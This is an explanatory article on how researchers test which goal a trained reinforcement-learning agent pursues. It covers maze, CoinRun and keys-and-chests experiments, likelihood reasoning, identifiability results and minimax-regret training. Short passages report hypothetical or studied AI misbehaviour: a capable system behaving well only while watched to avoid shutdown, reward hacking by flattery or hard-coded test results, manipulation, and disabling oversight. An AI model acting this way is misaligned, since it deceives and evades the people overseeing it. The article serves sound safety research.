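# Testing Which Goal a Trained Agent Pursues: Behavioural and Interpretability Evidence

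## The maze agent, its proxy and what a test has to show

Reinforcement learning trains a program, usually a neural network, by trial and error. The program acts, a rule scores the outcome, and a training algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers call the program an agent, and a trained agent often behaves as if it had a goal. That goal may not be the one its designers intended, and a high score in training does not show which goal it is.

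The standard small example is a simulated mouse in a maze. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) rewarded the mouse only for reaching a piece of cheese, which they put in the top-right corner of every training maze. The mouse learned to get there. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still found its way through the maze competently, but it often ignored the cheese and went to the top-right corner.

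A *policy* is the trained network's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The mouse's policy takes in a picture of the maze and gives a probability for each possible move. The *training reward* is the score that the training process gives the agent. The *training distribution* is the range of situations the agent meets in training and how often each comes up. The mouse trains on many different mazes, all with the cheese in the same place. The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to pursue, in this case reaching the cheese. A *proxy* is a different goal that correlates with the intended one in training, in this case reaching the top-right corner.

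Saying that a network "pursues" a goal need not imply that it wants anything. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count behaviour as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing the corresponding task well. Their definition requires neither a desire nor an internal representation of the goal. The word is useful because it helps predict behaviour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to seek one object at a time and then offered them pairs of objects they had never had to choose between. Although nothing in training constrained these choices, a single score per object, fitted to some of an agent's choices, predicted most of the others.

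### Why training leaves the choice open

When the cheese is in the corner, a policy that heads for the cheese and one that heads for the corner follow the same path and collect the same reward. If the cheese is in the corner in every training maze, the training algorithm cannot distinguish the two policies, because it uses only the reward.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact version, using their own mouse and cheese. Let $R$ be the reward function for the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ the one for the proxy. Let $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ be the total reward, discounted for delay, that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$ under $R$. They call a maze non-distinguishing when

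$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

that is, when every policy that is best at the proxy is also best at the intended goal. Such a maze never gives a training signal against pursuing the proxy well. More mazes of the same kind don't help, however many the designers generate.

A few training mazes with the cheese elsewhere may not stop the agent from learning the proxy. Suppose one maze in a thousand is like this, and total reward in any maze runs from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the proxy and ignores the cheese then falls short of the best possible average by at most 0.001. Real training stops at a policy that is roughly the best, so it could stop at this one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that if the share of mazes that distinguish the goal from the proxy is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates, at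 least one acceptable policy pursues the proxy. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but doesn't give its probability.

So something other than the reward must determine which goal the agent learns. Shah and colleagues point to chance, such as a network's random starting weights, and to inductive biases, the tendency of a given network and training algorithm to settle on some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy is easier to learn, because it rests on simpler features or because the agent gets feedback on it more often. "Go up and to the right" is plausibly a simpler rule than "find the cheese", at least for a network that has only found cheese in one place.

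But these biases are hard to predict without experiments. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, favouring colour over shape. Across more than a hundred training pipelines, Brown and Young found that agents tended to favour shape over colour, and that goals from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different target. Two agents with the same final training can therefore pursue different goals if their earlier training differed, so knowing only the last reward function is not enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

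Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based on feedback about behaviour alone can guarantee that an AI system answers questions honestly, even if the feedback is perfect. They consider a system that is asked about some facts its developers cannot observe. The developers want honest answers, but a system that instead gives whatever answer the evaluators would judge true does equally well in training, as long as the evaluators make no mistakes there.

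### Two faults and two questions

The mouse's failure is a case of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent trained with correct feedback competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

*Specification gaming* is scoring well on a flawed reward or instruction while defeating its purpose. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a simulated robot that had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting and placing a block is difficult, so the agent earned the reward by flipping the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the specification *incorrect* in specification gaming and *underspecified* in goal misgeneralization, where several goals fit the training data. Both can occur in one system, and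 *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how designers may specify a goal imperfectly and the system may then also generalize badly.

Neither label fits an agent with a *capability failure*, which means that it performs badly in a new situation because it no longer acts competently. For example, when Shah and colleagues turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. If the mouse had wandered into dead ends once the cheese moved, its failure to reach the cheese would not have been evidence that it was pursuing the corner.

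Which goal the mouse pursues is a separate question from which fault in its training produced that goal. Suppose one laboratory rewards its mouse for reaching the cheese, which always lies in the corner. A second laboratory means to do the same, but a bug in its code rewards the mouse for reaching the corner square, whether or not the cheese is there. In training, the two mice see the same mazes and earn the same rewards for the same moves, so the laboratories could end up with identical networks. Every test of those networks, including any inspection of their inner workings, would then give the same results, even though the fault in the first laboratory was bad generalization from a correct reward and the fault in the second was a wrong reward.

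Telling the two cases apart requires looking at the reward function. Langosco and colleagues note that an agent exploiting a wrong reward still scores highly on it, while an agent that has misgeneralized scores poorly on the training reward. If the cheese were moved, the second laboratory's code would still give its mouse full reward for standing in the empty corner, while the first laboratory's code would give none. To fix the problem, the second laboratory has to correct its code, but the first can leave the reward alone and vary where it puts the cheese. Real cases are harder to classify, partly because Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, which would make the cheese's fixed position a specification error too.

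### What the agent does and what its network computes

Evidence about the pursued goal comes in two kinds. Behavioural evidence is what the agent does when the goals conflict. Researchers get it by running a *decorrelation test* in environments, or under beliefs, where the proxy and the intended goal call for different actions. Moving the cheese isn't always enough. If the cheese lies on the only route to the corner, a mouse heading for the corner reaches the cheese just as fast as a mouse heading for the cheese, so the test can't show which goal the mouse is pursuing.

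The results may also not fit a single goal. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied one of the networks from the original mouse project. It went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others, and features of the maze, such as how close the cheese was, helped to predict which. This policy is better described by the conditions under which it pursues each goal than by a single goal such as reaching the corner.

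Behavioural evidence covers only the situations someone thought to try, and more test mazes cannot fully fix this. The limitation is tolerable with a mouse but more serious with a system that understands its own situation. Shah and colleagues imagine two highly capable systems. One does its task as intended. The other has a different goal but behaves exactly like the first throughout training, because it knows that its developers may shut it down if it misbehaves. For the same reason, it could behave as intended in any test that it recognized as a test.

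Internal evidence comes from the network itself. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes while processing one input. Researchers can study what information these numbers encode, and they can overwrite some of them to see whether the agent acts differently. Mini and colleagues found groups of activations about halfway through the network that track the position of the cheese. When they set a single activation to a high value at a spot where there was no cheese, the mouse often headed toward that spot.

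The first finding, that the network registers where the cheese is, does not by itself show that the agent pursues the cheese, since the same agent often goes to the corner instead. An agent can carry information about the intended goal and act on it only sometimes, or not at all. Overwriting the activations is a stronger test because it shows whether the information affects the choice of moves. Here it partly did, though the mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, much as it sometimes ignored real cheese, and was hard to steer to some places in the maze.

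### Why the answer matters

A mouse that goes to the wrong corner of a maze does no harm, but Langosco and colleagues argue that a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an agent that has lost its abilities can cause only accidents. Shah and colleagues give a small example of a capable agent with the wrong goal. The agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order alongside an expert partner that already knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following it. Although the agent could observe each penalty, it accumulated so many that it scored worse than if it had done nothing.

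Their everyday example is a hypothetical assistant that schedules Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. Alice likes to meet her friends in restaurants, so the goals "arrange meetings where Alice prefers" and "arrange meetings in restaurants" lead to the same bookings. When the pandemic starts, Alice wants video calls instead. An assistant with the first goal sets up a call, while one with the second keeps proposing restaurants and, if it is persuasive enough, may talk her into going.

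Language models present the same difficulty with higher stakes. In much of their training, a *grader* (an automated process or model) or human evaluators score their outputs. Doing the task well and winning approval usually go together, but a model can do one without the other. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at answering correctly. The result shows a gap between approval and correctness, but it doesn't show whether the systems were pursuing approval or had only picked up habits that happen to win it.

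*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes families of motives that could all do about equally well in training. An essay on the same framework, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, applies it to reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts that score well without doing the task. A model might do this out of *reward-seeking*, where its beliefs about what the grader rewards determine its behaviour. It might have a long-term goal and hack rewards to reach deployment with its influence intact. Or it might have a loose bundle of learned tricks, such as flattering the user or writing the expected test results directly into a program. The argument is conceptual, and its author concedes that it leaves out how a model's motives might change through reflection. Its predictions for the three kinds of model differ sharply. A more capable model with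 only the bundle of tricks is unlikely to pursue radically new strategies competently. A reward-seeker would have reason to look for new ways of obtaining reward, including manipulation, and a model with the long-term goal would have reason to disable the oversight that stands in its way.

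## Listing the rival goals and checking that they can be told apart

Before running any test, a researcher should write down every goal that fits the agent's behaviour in training, along with what each one predicts in each test. For the mouse, the list starts with reaching the cheese and reaching the top-right corner. The third candidate, which is hardly a goal, is a habit of taking the branch that leads up or right at each fork and turning back from dead ends. A stricter habit of only ever moving up or right wouldn't fit the training behaviour, because the route to the cheese often doubles back and the mouse would get stuck in many mazes.

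The table shows which move each candidate goal predicts at a fork. A run ends when the mouse reaches the cheese, as in the original mazes.

| Maze | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | Up and right by habit | Candidates that predict the same move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner; the route there starts upward | Up | Up | Up | All three |
| Cheese partway along the only route to the corner, which starts upward | Up | Up | Up | All three |
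| Cheese in the corner; the route there starts to the left, and the upward branch is a dead end | Left | Left | Up | Cheese and corner |
| Cheese down a side branch; the route to the corner starts upward | Down | Up | Up | Corner and habit |
| Cheese down a side branch; the route to the corner starts to the left, and the upward branch is a dead end | Down | Left | Up | None |

Mazes with the cheese in the corner are training mazes, so the researcher can check the habit against existing runs. Putting the cheese down a side branch creates a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner split. This test can't show whether the agent is pursuing the corner or following the habit if the route to the corner also starts upward. The last maze in the table separates all three candidates with one choice.

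It helps to mark the uninformative tests before looking at any results. When Langosco and colleagues made their agent choose between a yellow gem and a red line, they excluded the mazes where it had to cross the line to reach the gem, because touching the line there didn't show that the agent preferred it. In the remaining mazes, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time.

### What five choices are worth

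Suppose an agent follows its goal in 9 of 10 forced choices and takes the other branch in the tenth. At a decision square where the corner is up and the cheese is down, a corner-seeking mouse goes up with probability 0.9 and a cheese-seeking mouse with probability 0.1. One upward move therefore favours "corner" over "cheese" by 9 to 1. If the mouse goes up in five out of five such mazes, and the choices are independent, the ratio is

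$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^5 = 9^5 = 59{,}049.$$

The researcher multiplies their earlier odds by this *likelihood ratio*. If they had thought the cheese ten times as likely as the corner to be the goal, they should now favour the corner by about 5,900 to 1.

For "corner" against "up and right", the same five choices give a likelihood ratio of $(0.9/0.9)^5 = 1$, so they don't favour either goal, and five hundred more like them wouldn't either. A single leftward move in the table's last maze would be stronger evidence. A corner-seeking mouse goes left there with probability 0.9. If a mouse with the "up and right" habit splits its errors evenly between the two other branches, it goes left with probability 0.05, so the move favours "corner" by 18 to 1.

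The figure of 9 in 10 is an assumption that researchers can replace with a measurement. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, placed an invisible object in small mazes along with the yellow line that an agent was seeking. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time because it was in the way. At that rate, even an agent that always prefers one object would reach it first in only 8 of 10 runs. Each choice then favours the matching goal by 4 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and five matching choices favour it by 1,024 to 1.

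### Which mazes and which goals belong in the comparison

In a non-distinguishing maze, pursuing the proxy perfectly costs nothing on the intended goal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also define mazes that do distinguish the two goals, with a constant $C \geq 0$ for how costly the proxy has to be. With the same symbols as before, $R$ for the intended goal and $\tilde{R}$ for the proxy, a maze $\theta$ is *possibly C-distinguishing* when

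$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \left\{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\right\}.$$

In words, at least one policy that is best at the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best possible result on the intended goal. Other policies that are best at the proxy may lose nothing, which is why the definition includes the word "possibly". For example, suppose a run continues after the mouse reaches the cheese, and a maze has two equally short routes to the corner, one of which passes the cheese. A corner-seeking mouse may then collect the cheese by luck.

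A maze that is useless for training the proxy away can still work as a test. The definitions serve a study of training, so they classify a maze only by whether it penalizes pursuit of the proxy, but a tester can use any difference in behaviour, in either direction. The maze with the cheese on the only route to the corner is non-distinguishing, since the fastest way to the corner is also the fastest way to the cheese. But if the run again continues after the cheese, a mouse that stopped there would show that it wasn't seeking the corner.

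Friedl and colleagues give a criterion for which goals to list. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if the goals have exactly the same best policies under every training condition. They call a second goal *substantially divergent* if, in some condition, every policy that is best for it does very badly on the training objective. Their lemma assumes that training may produce any agent that is optimal in the training conditions. It states that if the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a substantially divergent goal, training may produce an agent that pursues the divergent goal in other conditions.

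The proof uses an agent that pursues the divergent goal optimally under all conditions. Because of the ambiguity, its behaviour in training is also optimal for the training objective, so training may produce it. Because of the divergence, it does very badly on that objective in at least one condition outside training. Training could also produce an agent that pursues the intended goal everywhere. The lemma assumes that training does not favour either agent, and it gives no probabilities. It would not apply to a training method with a known bias towards one goal.

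### What behaviour can reveal in principle

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour, but usually infinitely many reward functions would explain it. Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons for this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

*Representational unidentifiability* covers differences between reward functions that no experiment could reveal. Doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each state changes no choice. For example, four squares worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as four squares worth 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. These are the same goal on different scales, so the list needs only one of them. Amin and Singh also include the constant reward function, which makes all behaviour optimal, so an agent that doesn't care where it goes might still happen to walk to the corner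 every time.

*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when goals that would lead to different behaviour in other environments lead to the same behaviour in those tried so far. In Amin and Singh's example, an agent on a grid always takes a shortest path to square x. It may be rewarded only at x, or also at square y, which lies on one of those paths. Adding walls can distinguish these explanations and show how the two rewards compare. In one layout, for example, the agent prefers y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

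An observer who can design environments without restriction can remove experimental unidentifiability completely. Amin and Singh's procedure has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the $d$ states. In each state of a pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner, so its choice shows which state it values at least as much. A single environment can hold $d/2$ such pairs. About $\log_2 d$ environments leave one best state, and the same method finds the worst.
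2. For every remaining state, the observer offers a choice between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. Halving the range of possible $\alpha$ after each choice homes in on the point of indifference, for all the states at once.

If the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, the number of environments needed for an error of at most $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$, where $d$ is the number of states. A few dozen environments would be enough for a million states and an error of 0.01.

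The assumptions are strong. The agent must act optimally for one fixed reward function that isn't constant. The observer must see what the agent would do in every state and be able to rewire the environment in any way, including ways no maze allows. Amin and Singh also study an experimenter who can only build walls on a 10-by-10 grid, and so can learn only what the possible mazes reveal. They prove that an experimenter who picks each new maze for the largest guaranteed reduction in the set of remaining reward functions does nearly as well as the best possible plan, if allowed somewhat more mazes. In their simulations, even the best method that used a single maze had an average error of more than 5 on the square it misjudged most, when the highest reward was 10.

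The observer must also know the full set of states. If a state records only which square the mouse is on, no reward function over states can express "reach the cheese, wherever it is", and a cheese-seeking mouse would appear to change its goal from maze to maze. The procedure can identify the goal only if the observer has already included the cheese's position in the state.

If we don't assume that an agent acts optimally, observing it in more environments may not help tell its possible goals apart. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that when a person's rationality is unknown, any reward function fits any behaviour given a suitable planner, the procedure that turns rewards into actions. For example, a mouse that goes to the corner may want to be there and plan well, or may want to avoid the corner and always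 choose the worst action for that goal. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't identify the right one, because reversing both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the description.

The likelihood example also depends on the mouse being competent. If it acted against its goal in 9 of 10 choices, the same five trips to the corner would favour "cheese" by 59,049 to 1. Both explanations predict the same moves, so the choice between them matters little for predicting the mouse, but it does matter for saying what the mouse is trying to do. Competence is a reasonable assumption for a mouse that training has made good at reaching a rewarded place, but it is less secure for other agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) considers it unlikely that agents built on language models meet the usual assumptions, that behaviour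 is optimal or optimal with random errors.

A competent agent with a known goal can still be unpredictable, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. If a second drug then brings every patient to that level, knowing the AI's goal may not be enough to predict which treatment it will choose.

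The 40% contribute an advantage of 0.2 for treatment 1, averaged over all patients. There are no data for the other 60% at the new level, so the AI may believe anything from a complete advantage for treatment 1 to a complete advantage for treatment 0. Its expected total advantage for treatment 1 can therefore lie anywhere between $0.2 - 0.6 = -0.4$ and $0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8$, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

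Bellot and colleagues call an agent *weakly predictable* in a new environment if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if only one decision remains. They prove that observing the agent in more environments can narrow the range of possible decisions. If the agent learns that part of its environment has changed but not how, the observer cannot rule out any decision.

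These results assume that the observer knows the agent's goal. If the agent has instead internalized a proxy, and the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured outcome, the observer can infer nothing about the agent's choices in new environments. If the observer knows that the proxy counts at least 90% of good outcomes as good, they can infer that the medical AI's expected advantage from treatment 1 is at least −0.64, compared with at least −0.4 when they know the goal exactly.

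The predictions in the mouse's table also depend on beliefs, because they assume that the mouse can tell where the cheese is. A network that recognized cheese only in the top-right corner might head for that corner in every test because it expected cheese there. A careful list would include this possibility as a separate candidate.

### How the list goes wrong

The likelihood ratio compares only the goals on the list, and it can be very large even when all of them are wrong. Suppose each goal is expected to predict 9 choices in 10, and a mouse goes to the corner five times and to the cheese five times. "Corner" and "cheese" explain this record equally well, but it is about 165 times as likely under a coin toss as under either goal. The mouse could be following an unlisted rule, such as going for the cheese when it is close and for the corner otherwise. Researchers can catch some of these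 omissions by checking how often the best candidate is right in fresh mazes, as well as whether it beats its rivals. If it is right only 6 times in 10 instead of the expected 9, the list has left something out.

A goal missing from the list can agree with a listed one in every test. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in CoinRun, a platform game, to reach a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a tall wall. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. The goal "move right" explains this, but they point out that "go to the tall wall" does too. Further experiments favoured "move right", but they could run those experiments only because they had thought of the wall as a possible goal.

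The goals on the list may also be defined by concepts that the agent doesn't use. Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so it seemed to care more about colour than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek reproduced the result in simpler mazes and then swapped the red line for a green one. Many of their agents now preferred the line, as if they cared about shape after all.

Their explanation is based on how the agents receive images, as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using the red grid, the green grid or both. To an agent that relies on the green grid, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training, while a red line hardly shows up. This agent appears to follow colour when it takes a yellow gem over a red line, but appears to follow shape when it takes a green line over the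 same gem. A list of rival goals containing only colour and shape would therefore misdescribe it.

Tests on plain black backgrounds supported this account but did not fully explain the agents' choices. Agents were split roughly evenly between preferring a red line and preferring a green one, and this preference accounted for just over half of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line. One agent ranked the green line first, the red line second and the gem last, so it may have used shape as well as colour. These agents differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and their training mazes. A list of rival goals that fits one trained network may therefore not fit another trained by the same procedure.

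The formal results don't cover this problem, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and Amin and Singh's observer knows the states in advance. One practical response is to fit a description to the agent's choices instead of choosing between named goals. Brown and Young did this by giving each object a score, so that the difference between two objects' scores sets the probability of the agent choosing one over the other. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that never appeared as training goals, and the scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting. Averaging the scores by colour and shape showed that training an agent to seek one feature could also raise or lower the value it placed on another. A list containing only the training goal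 and its obvious proxy would miss this effect.

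## Building environments that separate the proxy from the intended goal

A decorrelation test has to break the link between the proxy and the intended goal without making the agent incompetent. Langosco and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on deep reinforcement learning agents, and later tests often adapt their designs. Two of their environments began as proposals on the AI Alignment Forum, where Evan Hubinger suggested a maze in which location could serve as a proxy and Matthew Barnett suggested one with keys and chests.

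Langosco and colleagues built their main environments by modifying Procgen, a suite of simple video games with automatically generated levels. They typically trained each agent on 100,000 levels. This variety keeps the agent from memorizing sequences of moves, which would leave it unable to play new levels whatever its goal. Except in one series of CoinRun experiments, the agents encountered the test environment only after training, so practice in it couldn't change the goal being tested.

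### Moving the target

The simplest change is to put the target somewhere else, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese and the mouse still went to the top-right corner. They also weakened the link between the cheese and the corner during training. Across a series of training runs, they placed the cheese randomly within a region around the corner, enlarging the region step by step from size 1 to size 16. They then tested the agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Agents trained with larger regions did better, but location remained a proxy until the region was quite large.

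This surprised them somewhat, because the corner no longer gives the cheese's exact position once the region is larger than one square. One possible explanation is that the mouse goes to the top right and then looks for the cheese there, which loses little reward if the region is small. Putting the cheese at the far end of the maze wouldn't separate this policy from plain corner-seeking, since both kinds of mouse would head for the top right. Putting it down a side branch a few squares from the corner could, because only the searching mouse would turn aside for it.

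Random placement can also miss positions where the agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept one maze's walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and moved the cheese to each of 122 squares. This gave them a map of the cheese positions each trained agent could handle. Some agents collected the cheese in most positions but failed in others. An average over random mazes would hide these failures, although a map of one maze doesn't show whether an agent fails in the same positions in other mazes.

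### Setting two features against each other

Moving the cheese separates an object from its usual location. To separate two features of the same object, such as its colour and shape, researchers can split them between two objects and make the agent choose. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. The yellow line's location was random during training, so no fixed position could serve as a proxy. In the test, the agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs.

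However, the agent may not have seen both objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that the software shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the line disappear in about half and the gem in about a fifth. An agent that goes to the only object it can see isn't showing a preference for yellow. The objects also differed in unintended ways. The gem was a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels.

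Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours and used only small mazes, where both objects stayed visible. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other, and ended each run when the agent reached either object. The first agent they trained this way still preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the missing lines can't be the whole explanation. But given the green-line results, even a clean result for one pair of objects is a poor basis for saying that agents prefer colour.

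The choice of features also affects which preference an agent shows. Brown and Young trained one agent to seek a red cross and another to seek a red diamond. The first strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while the second strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Across their single-stage agents, the cross shape had the most influence on later choices and the colour black had the least. The maze walls were also black, so black was a poor cue for finding an object. They trained only one agent per training procedure, so the difference between any two agents could be partly due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern across agents. To draw general conclusions about colour and shape, a tester should vary both and check that neither blends into the background.

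### Changing the proportions

The keys-and-chests environment tests which goal an agent pursues without introducing new objects. In Langosco and colleagues' version, the agent moves through a maze, picks up keys and uses one key to open each chest. It gets a reward for each chest it opens but none for collecting keys. The training mazes contain twice as many chests as keys, so every key is useful and an agent that collects all the keys does well. In the test mazes the ratio is reversed, so half of the keys are useless.

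The trained agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although this earned no extra reward and delayed the reward for the chest. Sometimes the agent tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays at the top right of the screen, and spent the rest of the run there with a chest still unopened.

Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Collecting keys is also a step towards the intended goal of opening chests, so an agent pursuing either goal will pick up some keys. The useful evidence is how many more keys the agent collects than it needs, and how long it spends collecting them. A tester who counted only opened chests could miss the difference, because an agent with the wrong goal may still open all of them eventually.

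### Counting the accidents

An agent that ignores a target will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues measured how often this happens in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin was at the right-hand end of every training level. They moved the coin to random places, made it invisible to the agent, and recorded how often the agent would have hit it anyway. This rate is the baseline for an agent that ignores the coin. If the baseline is 30% of levels, for example, then collecting a visible coin in 30% of levels is no evidence of coin-seeking.

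Even when the coin had always been at the end of the level in training, the agent missed a visible coin and ran on to the end less often than the baseline, an agent blind to the coin, would have. So the coin probably had some influence on the agent's path, although videos of it running past coins might suggest otherwise.

In the same series, Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small share of the *training* levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved the agent's pursuit of the coin in the test, and larger shares helped more. Anyone judging a claim about a trained agent's goal therefore needs to know about rare exceptions in its training data, because an agent trained with the coin nearly always at the end can have quite a different goal from one trained with it always there. Langosco and colleagues also recorded how often the agents died or got stuck, to separate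 these failures from runs in which an agent competently reached the wrong place.

### How rare the informative mazes can be

The 2% figure doesn't carry over to every environment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three environments on 13-by-13 grids with random walls. In each, they mixed mazes where the proxy and the intended goal call for much the same behaviour with *distinguishing* mazes, where pursuing the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. The share of distinguishing mazes ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The researchers compared ordinary training with methods that look for the informative mazes and repeat them, and tested agents only on distinguishing mazes.

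| Environment | Usual training maze | Distinguishing maze | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

The dish environment forces a mouse to choose between cheese and a dish. The mouse gets a reward for reaching the cheese, but a run ends when it reaches either object. It receives a stack of binary grids rather than a colour picture. One grid marks the walls, one the mouse and one the cheese, while six identical grids mark the dish.

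Abdel Sadek and colleagues included the extra copies of the dish's grid to make the dish easier to learn than the cheese, because they wanted a clear case of goal misgeneralization. With one grid each, the two objects were equally prominent, and all the training methods were fairly robust, even with few distinguishing mazes. More copies made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that sought the dish. The experiment is therefore good evidence about which training methods can overcome a proxy that is easier to learn, but it provides little evidence about how often an agent would confuse two equally visible objects.

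The ordinary method, *domain randomization*, samples training mazes from the fixed mix and rewards the agent for a good average. The alternatives use *regret*, which is how far a policy falls short of the best possible result in a maze. With $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ again standing for the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in maze $\theta$ under the intended goal, its regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

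Suppose the cheese is worth 1, loses 0.1% of its value with each step after the first, and is 20 steps away. The best policy earns $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$. A mouse that goes to an empty corner and stays there earns nothing, so its regret is 0.98. When the cheese is in the corner, the same mouse can have zero regret.

*Minimax regret* training looks for the policy whose worst regret in any maze is as small as possible:

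$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta} G^R(\pi;\theta).$$

A policy that observes the whole maze can in principle act optimally in every maze, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is 0. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of this, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and so also on average over any mix of mazes it meets later. With a tolerance of 0.001, ordinary training could accept a mouse that ignores the cheese in one maze in a thousand, but minimax regret training could not, because the mouse's regret in that maze would be close to 1.

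The guarantee holds only for mazes within the set that training can draw on. It also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare mazes, and that training can find the mazes with the most regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two practical approximations:

- *Prioritized level replay* samples mazes from the fixed mix, keeps up to 4,096 with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on those.
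- *ACCEL* does the same but also makes altered copies of the mazes it uses, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square.

Both need an estimate of the best possible result in each maze. The realistic estimate is the highest score any run has achieved in that maze during training. For comparison, the researchers also computed the true best result with an algorithm that wouldn't be available for most real tasks.

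Agents trained with domain randomization pursued the proxy when distinguishing mazes were rarer than the shares in the table. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer distinguishing mazes. When the cheese was usually in the corner, agents trained with any of these methods generalized correctly with 1% distinguishing mazes, and some did with less. ACCEL with the true best result performed best and was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. Prioritized replay with the realistic estimate was generally the weakest of the regret-based methods.

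These methods worked by training the agent on distinguishing mazes far more often than the fixed mix would have. The exception was keys and chests with the realistic estimate, where neither method increased the share of distinguishing mazes and ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. Because chests are scarce in those mazes, an agent seldom gets a high score by chance. If it has never opened more than one of three chests, one chest counts as the best possible result, and the estimated regret is small.

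When the mix contained no distinguishing mazes, the methods had none to repeat, and the edits in the main experiments couldn't create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL make edits that could, such as moving the cheese freely. This prevented goal misgeneralization even though the original mix contained only ordinary mazes. Someone still had to include the cheese's position among the things ACCEL could change.

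Training longer with domain randomization was a weak substitute for using regret-based methods. In the dish environment with 0.1% distinguishing mazes, agents gradually stopped pursuing the dish after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of these mazes, even 1.5 billion steps didn't bring them to the level that most regret-based methods reached in 200 million.

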